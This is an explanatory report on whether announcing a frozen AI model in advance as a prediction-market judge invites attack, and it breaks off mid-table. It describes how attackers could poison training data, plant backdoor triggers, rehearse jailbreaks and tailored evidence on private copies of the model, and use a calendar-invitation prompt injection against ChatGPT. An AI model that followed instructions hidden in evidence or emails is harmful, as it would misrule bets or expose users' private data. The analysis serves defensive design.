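# Naming a Frozen AI Model in Advance for High-Stakes Decisions: Does It Create a Target for Attackers?

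## What it means to name a frozen model in advance

Naming a frozen AI model in advance means announcing, before a decision is due, exactly which unchanging model will make it. Suppose a prediction market opens on 1 December 2026 on whether a new bridge will carry public traffic before 1 October 2027. On opening day, the organiser publishes which dated version of a language model will judge the question, what prompt it will receive, and which sources it may consult (the transport ministry's website and two newspapers). In October 2027, someone runs that model with that prompt on those sources, and the output determines who receives the money.

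A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say a dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A contract trading at 30 cents is therefore a public estimate that the event has about a 30 percent chance of happening. Settlement, which prediction markets call resolution, is the ruling on how the bet turned out. A small difference in wording can decide it. The platform Kalshi ran a market on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" and settled it as "no" after the executive said "Warner Brothers", according to The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts*.

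On the large prediction markets, people still decide the outcomes. At Kalshi, a staff member decides whether events have met the rules, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes, and a committee of the board can rule on disputes, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond. The proposal stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period, and a challenge can send the question to a vote among holders of the cryptocurrency UMA. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found 558 disputed events among some 140,000 on Polymarket up to October 2025. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposed that organisers lock in a language model as judge when they create the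 contract. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has objected that attackers can rehearse their attacks on a model they can inspect.

The model in such an arrangement is an AI judge, meaning that its output settles a question with consequences, such as who receives a payout. A frozen model version is a model whose weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, no longer change. People identify it by a dated version name or by a fingerprint of its file. The public commitment is an announcement of the model, prompt and sources that is made before the decision and is hard to reverse. The notice period is the time between that announcement and the decision, ten months in the bridge market.

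### What the organiser has to fix

Naming the model fixes only part of what shapes the ruling. The organiser also has to fix the prompt, decoding settings, tools and information sources, because changing any of them can change the answer even with the same model.

Even a model's name may not identify one fixed set of weights. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which gives retirement dates for Claude models, lists one model as both claude-opus-4-5-20251101 and claude-opus-4-5. A company could in principle point an undated name at a newer model, and Anthropic's names carry no date from version 4.6 on. Companies also retire hosted models. Suppose an organiser in early December 2025 had named Claude Sonnet 4.5 to settle a market one year later. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire the model, and withdrew it on 30 November. Requests to a retired model fail, so the market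 would have had no judge on its settlement date. The bridge market could name Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic does not expect to retire before 9 November 2027. A market settling in December 2027 would have only the promise of 60 days' warning. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, avoids this problem because traders can keep their own copies.

Decoding settings matter because a language model outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and software then picks one. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely one. At higher temperatures it draws at random, so two runs on the same evidence can end in opposite rulings. Wen and colleagues put 259 disputed Polymarket questions to five models, three times each. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 96 percent of the questions, and GPT-4o did so on 64 percent.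 A careful commitment would therefore state how many runs count and how to combine them (Wen and colleagues took the majority of three). The organiser may not be able to control the temperature, though. Anthropic, for example, removed that setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface. Even at a temperature of zero, runs can differ, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order round them differently, which occasionally changes which word is picked.

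The organiser can write most of the prompt in advance, but usually not the evidence that the model will judge. Gensyn, the company behind an AI-settled market called Delphi, tells market creators in *Settling a Market* to leave a placeholder in the prompt and paste the evidence there at settlement. Other AI judges fetch the evidence with a search tool, whose index and ranking change from day to day. In both cases, the organiser can fix where the evidence comes from but not what it will be, because the news about the bridge does not exist yet. No advance commitment can remove this gap, and most attacks on a named model exploit it.

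### How a hash exposes a swap

A cryptographic hash lets outsiders check later that nobody swapped the parts that can stay fixed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 64 characters long in the widely used SHA-256 format. The same file always gives the same string, even the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given string.

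The organiser of the bridge market computes one hash for the weights file and another for a text file that holds the prompt, the settings and the list of sources. The organiser then posts both hashes to a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries no single party can rewrite unnoticed. In October 2027 any trader can recompute the hashes from the files the organiser used and compare them with the posted ones, and a change to even one of the billions of weights would produce a mismatch.

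Gensyn extends the check from the model's files to the run itself. *How AI Settlement Works* describes the company's software, which makes an open-weight model produce identical output on different machines. Each run yields a receipt that records the model, the full prompt with the pasted evidence, and a hash of the computation. Anyone can repeat the run at home and see whether the hash matches. No such proof exists for hosted models, among which Gensyn lists GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6. Their weights sit on the provider's servers, so outsiders have no file to hash, and traders have to trust both the provider and the market's creator.

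A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that it was sound to begin with. An organiser could train a hidden preference into an open-weight model, publish its hash and pass every later check. The receipt doesn't verify the evidence given to the model either. Gensyn gives the example of a market on whether oil will exceed $120. If the creator enters a price of $107, the model returns "no" and the receipt confirms the computation. It would also confirm the computation if the creator entered a different price.

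### How training works, and the ways to attack it

In pretraining, developers feed a language model an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word fragment. The data cutoff is the date of the newest text in that collection. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Post-training uses its own data, some of it newer than the cutoff, so a little outside text can keep entering until the developer finishes training and the weights stop changing.

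Data poisoning means placing text in a model's training data to change how the model later behaves. Someone who expects to bet on construction projects could post pages around the web in which a builder's press release always counts as proof that a structure is open, and hope that model developers collect them. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The same pages could train a model to answer "yes" whenever a document contains a certain odd phrase, and the model would look normal in every test without that phrase.

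The other attacks change what the judge receives, not its weights. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model break rules it was trained or told to follow. If the bridge market's prompt restricts the judge to the ministry's own statements, a newspaper comment disguised as a new instruction from the organiser might get it to drop the restriction. A tailored input is a document, message or piece of evidence tuned to push a particular model towards a chosen output, with or without breaking a rule. An attacker might write an article about a ribbon-cutting on the unfinished bridge, try a thousand wordings on a private copy of the judge, and publish the one that most often leads it to conclude that traffic has begun. If that wording flips the ruling in 30 of 100 trial runs, its attack success rate is 30 percent. Transfer is the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was developed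 on. For example, the article might be tuned on an open-weight model and also mislead a hosted one.

The kind of attack depends on when the model receives the text. A misleading web page is a poisoning attack if a developer collects it for training, and an input attack if the judge retrieves it in October 2027.

### The four stages of a commitment

When the organiser names a model that already exists, the commitment goes through four stages. The attacks differ mainly because the attacker knows more at each successive stage.

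| Stage | What an attacker can know | Attacks open at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data cutoff | Little beyond the chance that some model will one day judge such questions | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| Between training and announcement | The model, once its developer releases it, but not the questions it will settle | Search for general jailbreaks; an organiser's choice of a model with a convenient bias |
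| Notice period | The model, the prompt, the sources and the question | Tailored inputs and jailbreaks, rehearsed on the exact arrangement |
| Decision | All of that, plus the real evidence | Delivery of the prepared input; tampering with a source; false data or selective reruns by whoever operates the judge |

A public commitment stops the organiser from switching models later, but the organiser can still pick a favourable model between its training and the announcement. On Delphi, the person who creates a market chooses the judge from a curated list, writes the prompt and keeps a position in that market, according to Gensyn's *Building Delphi*. The creator could try the question with several invented news reports on every model in the list and name the one that favours their position in doubtful cases. As a defence, traders can run the same trials before they bet.

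The notice period lets an attacker target the model more precisely. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* sets out the ideal that a ruling should depend on what happened and on the state of the world, never on who has bet what. Fixing the weights and the prompt before the market opens serves this ideal by cutting the direct link between bets and ruling, but bettors can still influence the ruling indirectly by changing what is published. A trader with a large stake in "yes" can publish articles, edit reference pages or lobby a local newspaper, and the frozen model will process the results as evidence.

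An attacker may not need to understand the model at all if they can change the sources it uses when it makes the decision. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which was settled using maps by the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before settlement, the map changed to show the town as captured. The market settled as "yes", and the false advance then disappeared from the map. The institute said the edit was unapproved. A frozen AI judge with the same map as its only source would presumably have ruled the same way, so the choice of sources deserves as much suspicion as the choice of model.

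Attacks can also span several stages. A backdoor planted before the cutoff does nothing until someone places its trigger in the evidence, so the attacker still needs access to a source of evidence when the decision is made.

### Naming a trained model and naming a future one

The table assumes that training ended before the announcement. If it did not, an attacker's opportunities depend on four dates: the announcement (A), the last day outside text can enter the model's training (T), the day the model becomes available to the public (R), and the decision (D). An attacker who reacts to the announcement can poison the training data only between A and T, and can rehearse inputs on the exact model only from A or R, whichever is later, until D.

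If the organiser of the bridge market names a model that is already public, T has passed. The announcement comes too late to prompt any poisoning, and the attacker has the full ten months to rehearse. Suppose the organiser instead names whatever flagship model a certain company releases next, that training on that model takes in its last outside text on 1 March 2027, and that the release follows on 1 July. The attacker then has only three months to rehearse on the exact model, though they can practise on the company's older models before that and hope the results transfer. But they also have three months to poison a model whose future use is public knowledge.

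Whether it is safer to name a trained model or a future one depends on how hard poisoning and rehearsal turn out to be in practice. Naming a trained model prevents the poisoning that the announcement would have provoked from an attacker who knew the target and the payoff. However, somebody may already have poisoned the model on a guess that it would be chosen.

An organiser can also name a future model by accident. As a precaution, a contract might provide that if the named model retires, its developer's recommended replacement takes over. That replacement may not exist when the contract is signed, so attackers would again have a chance to poison it. For example, Anthropic now lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the replacement for Claude Opus 3, but Opus 4.8 did not exist when the company gave notice of Opus 3's retirement in June 2025. An undated model name carries the same risk if the developer can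 point it to a different model.

### Where such commitments exist

As of late 2026, the clearest live case with money at stake is Delphi, which Gensyn opened in April 2026. Gensyn's chief executive, Ben Fielding, said in The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026) that a market's creator selects the model before the market exists and that the model's weights are fixed from then on. Outsiders can verify this for open-weight models but have to take it on trust for hosted ones. Each market runs on its own blockchain contract, which Gensyn cannot rewrite after launch, and traders can see the model, the prompt and the sources before they bet. The creator still has to trigger the settlement by hand within 24 hours of the market's close, so a creator who dislikes the coming verdict can let the deadline pass. Traders then receive the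 value of their positions at the closing price, according to *Innovations in Prediction Markets* by Gaspar, a strategist at the trading firm FalconX.

Delphi is also young. At launch, Gensyn reported "millions" in trading volume from a test phase, whereas Polymarket's disputed markets alone had drawn about $972 million by Wen and colleagues' count. Hall's version of the idea is still a proposal for the big platforms. It would make a hosted or open model, committed on a blockchain, the standard way to settle hard contracts. a16z crypto, which published the proposal, has a commercial interest in it as an investor in Gensyn.

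Researchers have tested AI judges on old cases. DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the five models that Wen and colleagues tried, agreed with the UMA voters' final ruling in 89.58 percent of disputes, though the voters may have been wrong. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, compared single models with groups of models on 1,189 settled markets. Nobody stood to gain from fooling the judge in either experiment, so we can't infer from them how well a named model would resist attack.

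An AI system already works on real arbitration disputes, but a person issues the ruling. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a tool for two-party cases where both sides consent, at first with claims of up to $25,000, according to the National Law Review. The tool has since opened to commercial cases. The association's *AI Arbitrator* overview explains that the system summarises the claims, analyses the issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The overview refers to the software by release number, such as 1.6, but does not commit the association to a frozen model version. The law may not yet allow AI a much larger role. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI.

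For funding and peer review, the commitment is better understood as a proposal. Gensyn suggests that its analysis would carry over to other automated judgments, such as grading a benchmark, screening a résumé or ruling on a content-moderation appeal. A grant round or a conference has the same structure, with a published deadline and a prize for whoever persuades the judge. But the case for the commitment is weaker there in one respect, because a grant applicant writes the main piece of evidence and submits it directly to the judge, whereas the bridge market's attacker has to get a misleading article into a newspaper or onto a ministry's website.

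## The case for naming the model in advance

People who want to name an AI judge in advance usually begin with the system it would replace. Holders of UMA tokens have settled Polymarket's disputed bets since 2022, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. Anyone can buy the tokens, and holders may vote on questions they have bet on. Supporters argue that a frozen model has no bets and that traders can examine it before they bet.

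### How token holders settle a dispute

The first challenge to a proposed outcome leads to a second proposal, and a challenge to that one sends the question to a vote (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, Barron's). Token holders argue the case on Discord and vote for 48 to 96 hours, while trading in the contract continues. Each token carries one vote. Voters have to stake their tokens, and those on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners.

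Polymarket says this penalty gives voters a strong reason not to vote against a verifiable outcome. But the penalty falls on anyone who votes against the majority, whether or not the majority is right. A small holder who expects a few large holders to vote for a false outcome saves money by joining them.

Polymarket told Barron's that only 0.21 percent of its markets had triggered a UMA vote over the previous twelve months, but many of those markets are large. In April 2026 token holders settled 230 contracts with a combined trading volume of more than $1 billion, up from 79 contracts six months earlier, according to Outlook Money. In June a $345 million market stalled over whether an interim agreement with Iran met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026). EconoTimes' *Polymarket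 Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported another dispute on 6 December 2026, after traders had challenged two proposals to settle a market as "yes".

### A minerals deal, a suit and a phone call

In March 2025, Polymarket had a $7 million contract on whether Ukraine would agree before April to a deal on American access to its minerals. Between 24 and 25 March the price of "yes" rose from 9 cents to a dollar, although Ukraine had not officially agreed to anything, according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025). The contract paid out as "yes" after the owner of a wallet called BornTooLate.Eth, whose stake was among the five largest, voted that way with about 1.3 million tokens. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling contradicted its own clarification of the rules but gave no refunds.

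Many traders called this an attack, and UMA's supporters denied it. The sums involved don't fit a simple theft. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) estimated that a stake of that size would have cost more than $2 million to build, whereas the contract's biggest winner made only about $55,000. The owner had also started buying tokens more than a year earlier. But a voter keeps the tokens after the vote and can use them again, and at the price of 51 cents that Barron's gave in May 2026, the same stake would cost only about $660,000.

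Gensyn attributes the minerals vote to one holder with more than 25 percent of UMA's token. That can't be a share of all tokens, because the market value Barron's reported implies a supply of about 90 million, and 1.3 million is 1.4 percent of that. The figure could be a share of the votes cast in that dispute, since many holders don't vote.

A much bigger market that summer, with more than $200 million in trades, was on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. The result depended on what counted as a suit. Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The BBC and the New York Post called the outfit a suit, according to a16z crypto, but others objected that it had no tie and was not a matching set. The first ruling was "yes", but a UMA vote changed it to "no". In *The Polymarket community is raising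 awareness about an oracle attack*, Vasileva reported the backlash among traders. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected the claims of manipulation, according to Wen and colleagues.

An AI judge would have had to interpret the same ambiguous word. But if the model and its prompt had been public in May, any trader could have given it a description of a dark jacket worn without a tie, read the answer and bet accordingly.

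The third case shows how a market's price can come to reflect how voters plan to vote more than what happened. In March 2026, a $12 million market was open on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one. On the evening of 29 March, the price of "yes" rose as high as 96.5 cents without any fresh news. Devor links the rise to a UMA voter with roughly a tenth of the votes, who had announced a "yes" vote on Discord. Then Polymarket declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market settled as "no".

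Gensyn's *The Prediction Markets We Were Promised* argues that such late decisions spoil the forecast as well as the payout. Polymarket can "clarify" almost any part of a market's rules until the final ruling, so traders have to guess both what will happen in the world and what the platform and the voters will do, and some traders specialise in betting on disputes.

Suppose traders think that the bridge from the earlier example has a 30 percent chance of opening on time, and that one ruling in ten is wrong, whether or not it does. A "yes" contract then pays out with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, so it should trade at 34 cents. A reader who knows the error rate can work back from that price to 30 percent. Nobody can do that if the error rate depends on what a few anonymous token holders have bet.

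### Who holds the votes

Barron's randomly sampled 50 Polymarket markets that UMA votes had settled over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had a live bet on the outcome, and in every case the vote matched the bet. Someone who honestly believes the answer is "yes" will buy "yes" and vote for it too, so the match alone doesn't prove bad faith. Lambur told Barron's that these votes were too small to have changed any result.

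*The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation published the same month (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), counted more than 1,150 disputed Polymarket bets since the start of the year. According to Finance Magnates, the Journal linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found a voter with a direct financial stake in roughly one dispute in five. That share is far below the one in Barron's sample. Barron's looked only at markets that had gone to a vote, which would explain some of the gap if the Journal also counted disputes that ended earlier.

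According to the reports, a few wallets hold most of the power. The ten largest have more than half of the votes in most disputes, according to the Journal, and nine wallets cast roughly half of all votes on Polymarket disputes over three years, according to Outlook Money. All UMA tokens were worth about $46 million in May 2026, so half of them would have cost $23 million at that price, and a majority of those that usually vote would have cost less. Such a large purchase would drive the price up. A month earlier, the voters had settled contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume. The tokens look cheap compared with the bets they decide, even though volume overstates what a corrupt vote could win, since the same contract can change hands many times.

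The conflict of interest also arises outside crypto. Credit default swaps are contracts that pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt, and committees of large market participants vote on whether a default has occurred. a16z crypto notes that critics have accused those committees of opacity, conflicts of interest and inconsistent rulings.

### Hall's four aims

In January 2026, Andrew Hall set four requirements for any method of settling bets: it should resist manipulation, get most rulings right, let traders see beforehand exactly how it will work, and favour no trader or outcome. Hall thinks that human committees struggle most with manipulation and neutrality, and that UMA's votes suffer from dominant token holders and conflicts of interest. He proposes committing to a model and its prompt when the contract is created.

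Hall argues that once the weights are fixed, an attacker can manipulate the decision only by corrupting the sources the model reads or by poisoning its training data. Hall accepts that poisoning is possible but considers it much harder than bribing a committee member, because the attacker would have to act far in advance of the contract, at significant cost and with an uncertain payoff. The timing is the strongest part of the argument. Anyone who poisoned an existing model had to do so before knowing which question it would settle or which answer would be profitable, whereas someone who bribes a voter knows both. However, Hall gives no figures for the cost of poisoning.

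Hall makes a more modest claim about accuracy. Models will misread articles and invent facts, but traders who know which model will rule can allow for its tendencies. "The model doesn’t have to be perfect; it has to be predictable," Hall writes. As in the 34-cent calculation, a known error rate does little harm to the forecast, but a trader who was right about the bridge still loses money if the model rules incorrectly.

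Committing in advance to a model, a prompt and a set of permitted sources makes the process transparent, because traders can inspect all three and stay away if they dislike them. It also supports neutrality, since a model owns no tokens and nobody can bribe it. The model will have biases, but they existed before anyone placed a bet.

Hall also lists weaknesses. Attackers could plant stories in the sources a contract relies on. This would be very expensive in a major newspaper but may be feasible on a smaller site, so the prompt should draw on several independent sources. If every market's creator picks a different model, traders will find it hard to compare contracts, and their money will be spread thinly across them. Hall therefore wants platforms to start with low-stakes contracts and settle on well-tested defaults.

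A commitment can also lock in a mistake. In another of Hall's examples, a market on the end of a US government shutdown had to follow the website of the Office of Personnel Management. Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the office updated its site a day later, and traders who had bet on the 12th lost. As with the Myrnohrad map, freezing the model would not have helped. Hall leaves it to people to decide what to do when a model gives an obviously wrong answer. If they may correct a ruling after the bets are in, they regain some of the discretion that made UMA's votes suspect.

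The main advocates have a commercial interest in the idea. Hall advises technology companies and blockchain protocols and works with a research lab at a16z, which has invested in Gensyn. Gensyn runs a market of the proposed kind. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to examine the assumptions closely.

### Gensyn's argument for a higher threshold

Gensyn supports the proposal with a mathematical result. Its design keeps UMA's two steps. In the report layer, a frozen model would give the first answer, instead of the person with a bond who gives it on Polymarket. In the dispute layer, token holders can overturn that answer if the share of votes against it reaches a threshold, α. UMA's threshold is one half, and Gensyn wants a higher one. The error rate, ε, is the probability that the first answer is wrong.

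Now suppose that an attacker wants a false ruling and that every other voter votes for the truth. What the attacker needs depends on the first answer:

- If it is correct, which happens with probability 1 − ε, the attacker has to overturn it and needs at least a share α of the votes.
- If it is wrong, which happens with probability ε, the attacker only has to stop the honest voters from correcting it. They cannot reach α once the attacker holds more than 1 − α.

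With a 95 percent threshold, an attacker needs 95 percent of the votes to overturn a correct answer but only a little over 5 percent to keep a false one from being overturned.

Gensyn measures how easy each attack is by the share of votes that the attacker can do without. That share is 1 − α when the first answer is correct and α when it is wrong. Multiplying each by the probability of its case and taking the larger product gives what Gensyn calls the vulnerability:

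max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}

Raising the threshold decreases the first product and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting (1 − ε)(1 − α) = εα and expanding the left side gives 1 − ε − α + εα = εα, so α = 1 − ε. At that threshold the vulnerability is ε(1 − ε).

For a model that errs 5 percent of the time, the best threshold is 95 percent and the vulnerability is 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75 percent. A simple majority rule with the same model would have a vulnerability of 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5 percent, ten times as high. These percentages are scores for comparing designs, not predicted rates of false rulings.

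The result holds only if the first answer doesn't depend on the stakes, so that ε stays the same whoever has bet on what. Polymarket's system doesn't meet this condition because a bettor can post the first proposal. The designer then has to allow for every possible error rate. If the first answer is always wrong (ε = 1), the vulnerability is α, and if it is always right (ε = 0), the vulnerability is 1 − α. The worst case is the larger of the two, and the lowest any threshold can make it is 1/2, at α = 1/2.

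UMA's majority rule is already the best one when bettors can write the first answer, and raising the threshold alone would make things worse. At 95 percent, a bettor could propose a false outcome and defend it with just over 5 percent of the votes, and the voter who moved the Trump–Xi market had about 10 percent. If the first answer were neutral, a high threshold would keep even the nine largest wallets, which hold half the votes, from overturning a correct ruling.

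The assumption that everyone else votes for the truth is generous. It is reasonable for a question such as whether it rained on Tuesday, but honest people disagreed about Zelensky's jacket. In a case like that, 95 percent of voters would hardly ever agree to overturn the model's first answer, so it would in effect be final. Gensyn recognises that some questions have no clear factual answer and leaves them for later work.

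### How often models agree with the voters

Wen and colleagues come closest to measuring the error rate that the formula needs. They tested five models on 259 disputed markets, giving each model a web search tool and telling it to apply Polymarket's rules using only information from before UMA's decision. The table compares each model's majority answer with the actual ruling.

| Model | Agreed with UMA's ruling | Same answer in all three runs |
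|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 of 259 (89.6%) | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 231 of 259 (89.2%) | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 228 of 259 (88.0%) | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 203 of 259 (78.4%) | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 185 of 259 (71.4%) | 86.1% |

Only four cases separate the top three models, so the order among them means little. GPT-4o Search Preview, in the last row, usually gave consistent answers but disagreed with the voters more often than any other model, so a consistent model is not necessarily an accurate one. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

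If the voters were always right, DeepSeek's error rate on disputed markets would be 10.4 percent. Gensyn's formula would then give a recommended threshold of 89.6 percent and a vulnerability of 9.3 percent. That vulnerability is about twice the figure in Gensyn's example but still far below 50 percent.

The voters were probably not always right, however, and supporters of an AI judge can hardly assume they were. If the minerals contract is in the sample, a model that correctly found no deal was marked wrong. Wen and colleagues don't say who was right in the 27 cases where DeepSeek and the voters differed, so DeepSeek's true error rate could be lower or higher than 10.4 percent. Also, only an instruction kept the models from using later web pages, so a model that ignored it might have read about the ruling itself.

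A second experiment in the same study bears on Gensyn's advice to write more precise contracts to prevent disputes over meaning. Four models read only the rules and dates of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets and tried to tell which were which. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mostly from later events, such as conflicting reports or a late official confirmation. Careful wording may still help, because a flaw these models missed can still cause a dispute. But if the researchers are right, even a well-drafted contract will sometimes need a judge who can interpret it.

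### When bettors influence the evidence

Bettors can still influence a frozen model through the evidence it reads, and Gensyn's definition of neutrality doesn't rule this out. The definition lets the answer depend on the state of the world, which includes any article a bettor has planted. The model can therefore meet the definition and still give the answer the bettor wanted. Gensyn considers the manipulation of sources, such as the weather sensor behind a Paris temperature market, a separate problem and has put off a full treatment of it.

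Suppose a prepared article raises the model's error rate on one question from 5 to 40 percent. Gensyn doesn't work through such a case, and the 40 percent is invented. With the threshold still at 95 percent, the formula's two products are 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, so the vulnerability rises from 4.75 to 38 percent. Lowering the threshold to 60 percent, the best value for the new error rate, would reduce it to 24 percent. The table applies the same formula to other thresholds.

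| Votes needed to overturn the model | Vulnerability at a 5% error rate | Vulnerability at a 40% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 30% |
| 60% | 38% | 24% |
| 70% | 28.5% | 28% |
| 95% | 4.75% | 38% |

The organiser can't choose the best row for each situation, because traders want to know the threshold before they bet and a successful attack may go unnoticed until the ruling. An organiser who feared an error rate anywhere between 5 and 40 percent could set the threshold at about 70 percent and keep the vulnerability below 30 percent in either case. That is still better than the one-half guarantee of UMA's rule, but it loses most of the tenfold improvement.

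At a 40 percent error rate, a simple majority looks safer in the table than the 95 percent threshold, but only because Gensyn counts just the larger of the two products. If we add the products instead, the total is 41 percent for the 95 percent threshold and 50 percent for the majority rule, so the high threshold is slightly safer. With either method, most of the protection comes from the low error rate, and a high threshold is valuable only while that rate stays low.

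Gensyn concedes that the pattern of a model's errors matters as well as their number. If a model is wrong 5 percent of the time in a market with five possible winners, and its errors fall evenly on the four wrong ones, someone who has bet on a particular wrong winner will get that result only 1.25 percent of the time. Gensyn's refined formula gives a threshold of 98.7 percent and a vulnerability of 1.2 percent for this case. A yes-or-no market has only one wrong answer, so it gets no such benefit.

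The errors of real models aren't spread evenly either. Models tend to favour whichever account sounds more confident, Gensyn notes, and are more reliable in some subjects, languages and periods than in others. Anyone can learn these patterns, and Gensyn says they make an attack easy for someone who plans ahead. In the bridge market, a trader who knew that the judge favoured confident wording could issue a confidently worded press release.

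Gensyn suggests testing a candidate model on old questions with known answers and paying people to find its biases. Such tests could expose a tendency to favour confident wording before the organiser names the model. But they would measure its error rate on ordinary evidence, which nobody had written to fool that particular model.

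## The case that a named model becomes a target

An attacker who wants to write evidence that fools a particular model needs that model to practise on, and a public commitment reveals which one to get. Vitalik Buterin made the general objection in January 2024, two years before Andrew Hall's proposal, in the essay *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*. He argued that the designers of any blockchain application in which an AI model enforces the rules have to choose between two bad options.

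### Buterin's dilemma

Outsiders can't verify how a closed model works and have to trust whoever runs it, which makes the application no better than an ordinary company's server. Anyone can inspect an open model, but an attacker can also download it, tune an attack in private until it works, and replay that attack on the live system.

A private copy of the model lets an attacker test many attempts in secret. Someone who wanted to mislead an official at Kalshi could hardly send that official a thousand versions of a fake news report and note the reaction to each, because the official would soon become suspicious. The same person could run all thousand through a downloaded copy of the bridge market's judge without the organiser finding out.

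With a zero-knowledge proof, an organiser could keep the judge's weights hidden and still prove that the promised model was used, by showing that the computation followed the agreed steps. Buterin considers this only a partial answer, partly because such proofs require a lot of extra computation. Hiding the weights also doesn't prevent black-box attacks, in which an attacker sends inputs, reads the answers and keeps whatever works, or trains an imitation on those answers and attacks the imitation. And whoever picks the training data could more easily plant a preference unnoticed, because outsiders can't search for one in a model they can't examine. Bettors would have to trust the organiser again, which the public commitment was supposed to make unnecessary.

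Buterin suggests defending against black-box attacks by strictly limiting who can query the hidden model and how often. Nobody can do that with a model on general sale. If the bridge market names Claude Fable 5.2, its weights are hidden, so an attacker can't use methods that require them, but can still buy as many trial runs as they can afford. The provider may notice thousands of nearly identical queries. But supporters of the commitment want traders to be able to test the judge before they bet, and attackers can use any such access to practice their attacks.

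### An AI that hands out money

Buterin returned to the subject in September 2025, after Eito Miyamura, the founder of EdisonWatch, demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT. OpenAI had just let users connect the chatbot to services such as Gmail and Google Calendar. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025) explains that an attacker needs only the victim's email address to send them a calendar invitation containing a jailbreak. When the victim asks ChatGPT to check the calendar, the model processes the invitation and can follow the attacker's instructions, for example to search the victim's private emails.

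Buterin warned that if an AI allocates public funding, people will put a jailbreak plus "gimme all the money" wherever they can. Every applicant has a reason to try this, even if nobody announces the model beforehand. An announcement increases the danger because it lets applicants test the jailbreak before they submit it.

Some of those who replied to Buterin were less worried. One suggested that smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, could restrict what the AI can do. That would stop a jailbroken judge from emptying a fund all at once, but it wouldn't help the bridge market, where the attacker only wants the judge to answer "yes", which is a permitted answer. Sreeram Kannan, the founder of the crypto project EigenLayer, thought developers would solve jailbreaks fairly quickly. Even if he is right about future models, a market that has committed to an old version keeps that version's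 weaknesses.

### When an attack pays

An attack is worth making when

p × V > C

where p is the chance that it succeeds, V is the prize and C is what it costs. Naming a frozen model can change all three.

The notice period mainly affects p, because it gives the attacker time for more attempts. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 produces an input that gets the wrong ruling. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. An attacker who makes ten private attempts has about a 1 percent chance of finding a working input, and one who makes 5,000 has about a 99 percent chance.

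Rehearsing an attack on a named model can be very cheap. UMA's own AI tool for settling questions, OOTruthBot, costs about half a cent per ruling, according to Kota, and a rehearsal need not cost more. At that price, 5,000 attempts cost $25. A judge that searches the web and reasons at length would be more expensive, but even at a dollar per run, 5,000 attempts would cost $5,000.

The 99 percent figure assumes that the attempts are independent, so that each has the same 1-in-1,000 chance however many have failed before it. That assumption may be badly wrong. For example, if nine models in ten have no usable flaw and each attempt on the tenth has a 1 percent chance of success, the average success rate is still 1 in 1,000, but even a very long search would succeed against at most one model in ten.

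| Private attempts | Cost at half a cent each | Chance of success if every attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance | Chance of success if only one model in ten has a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
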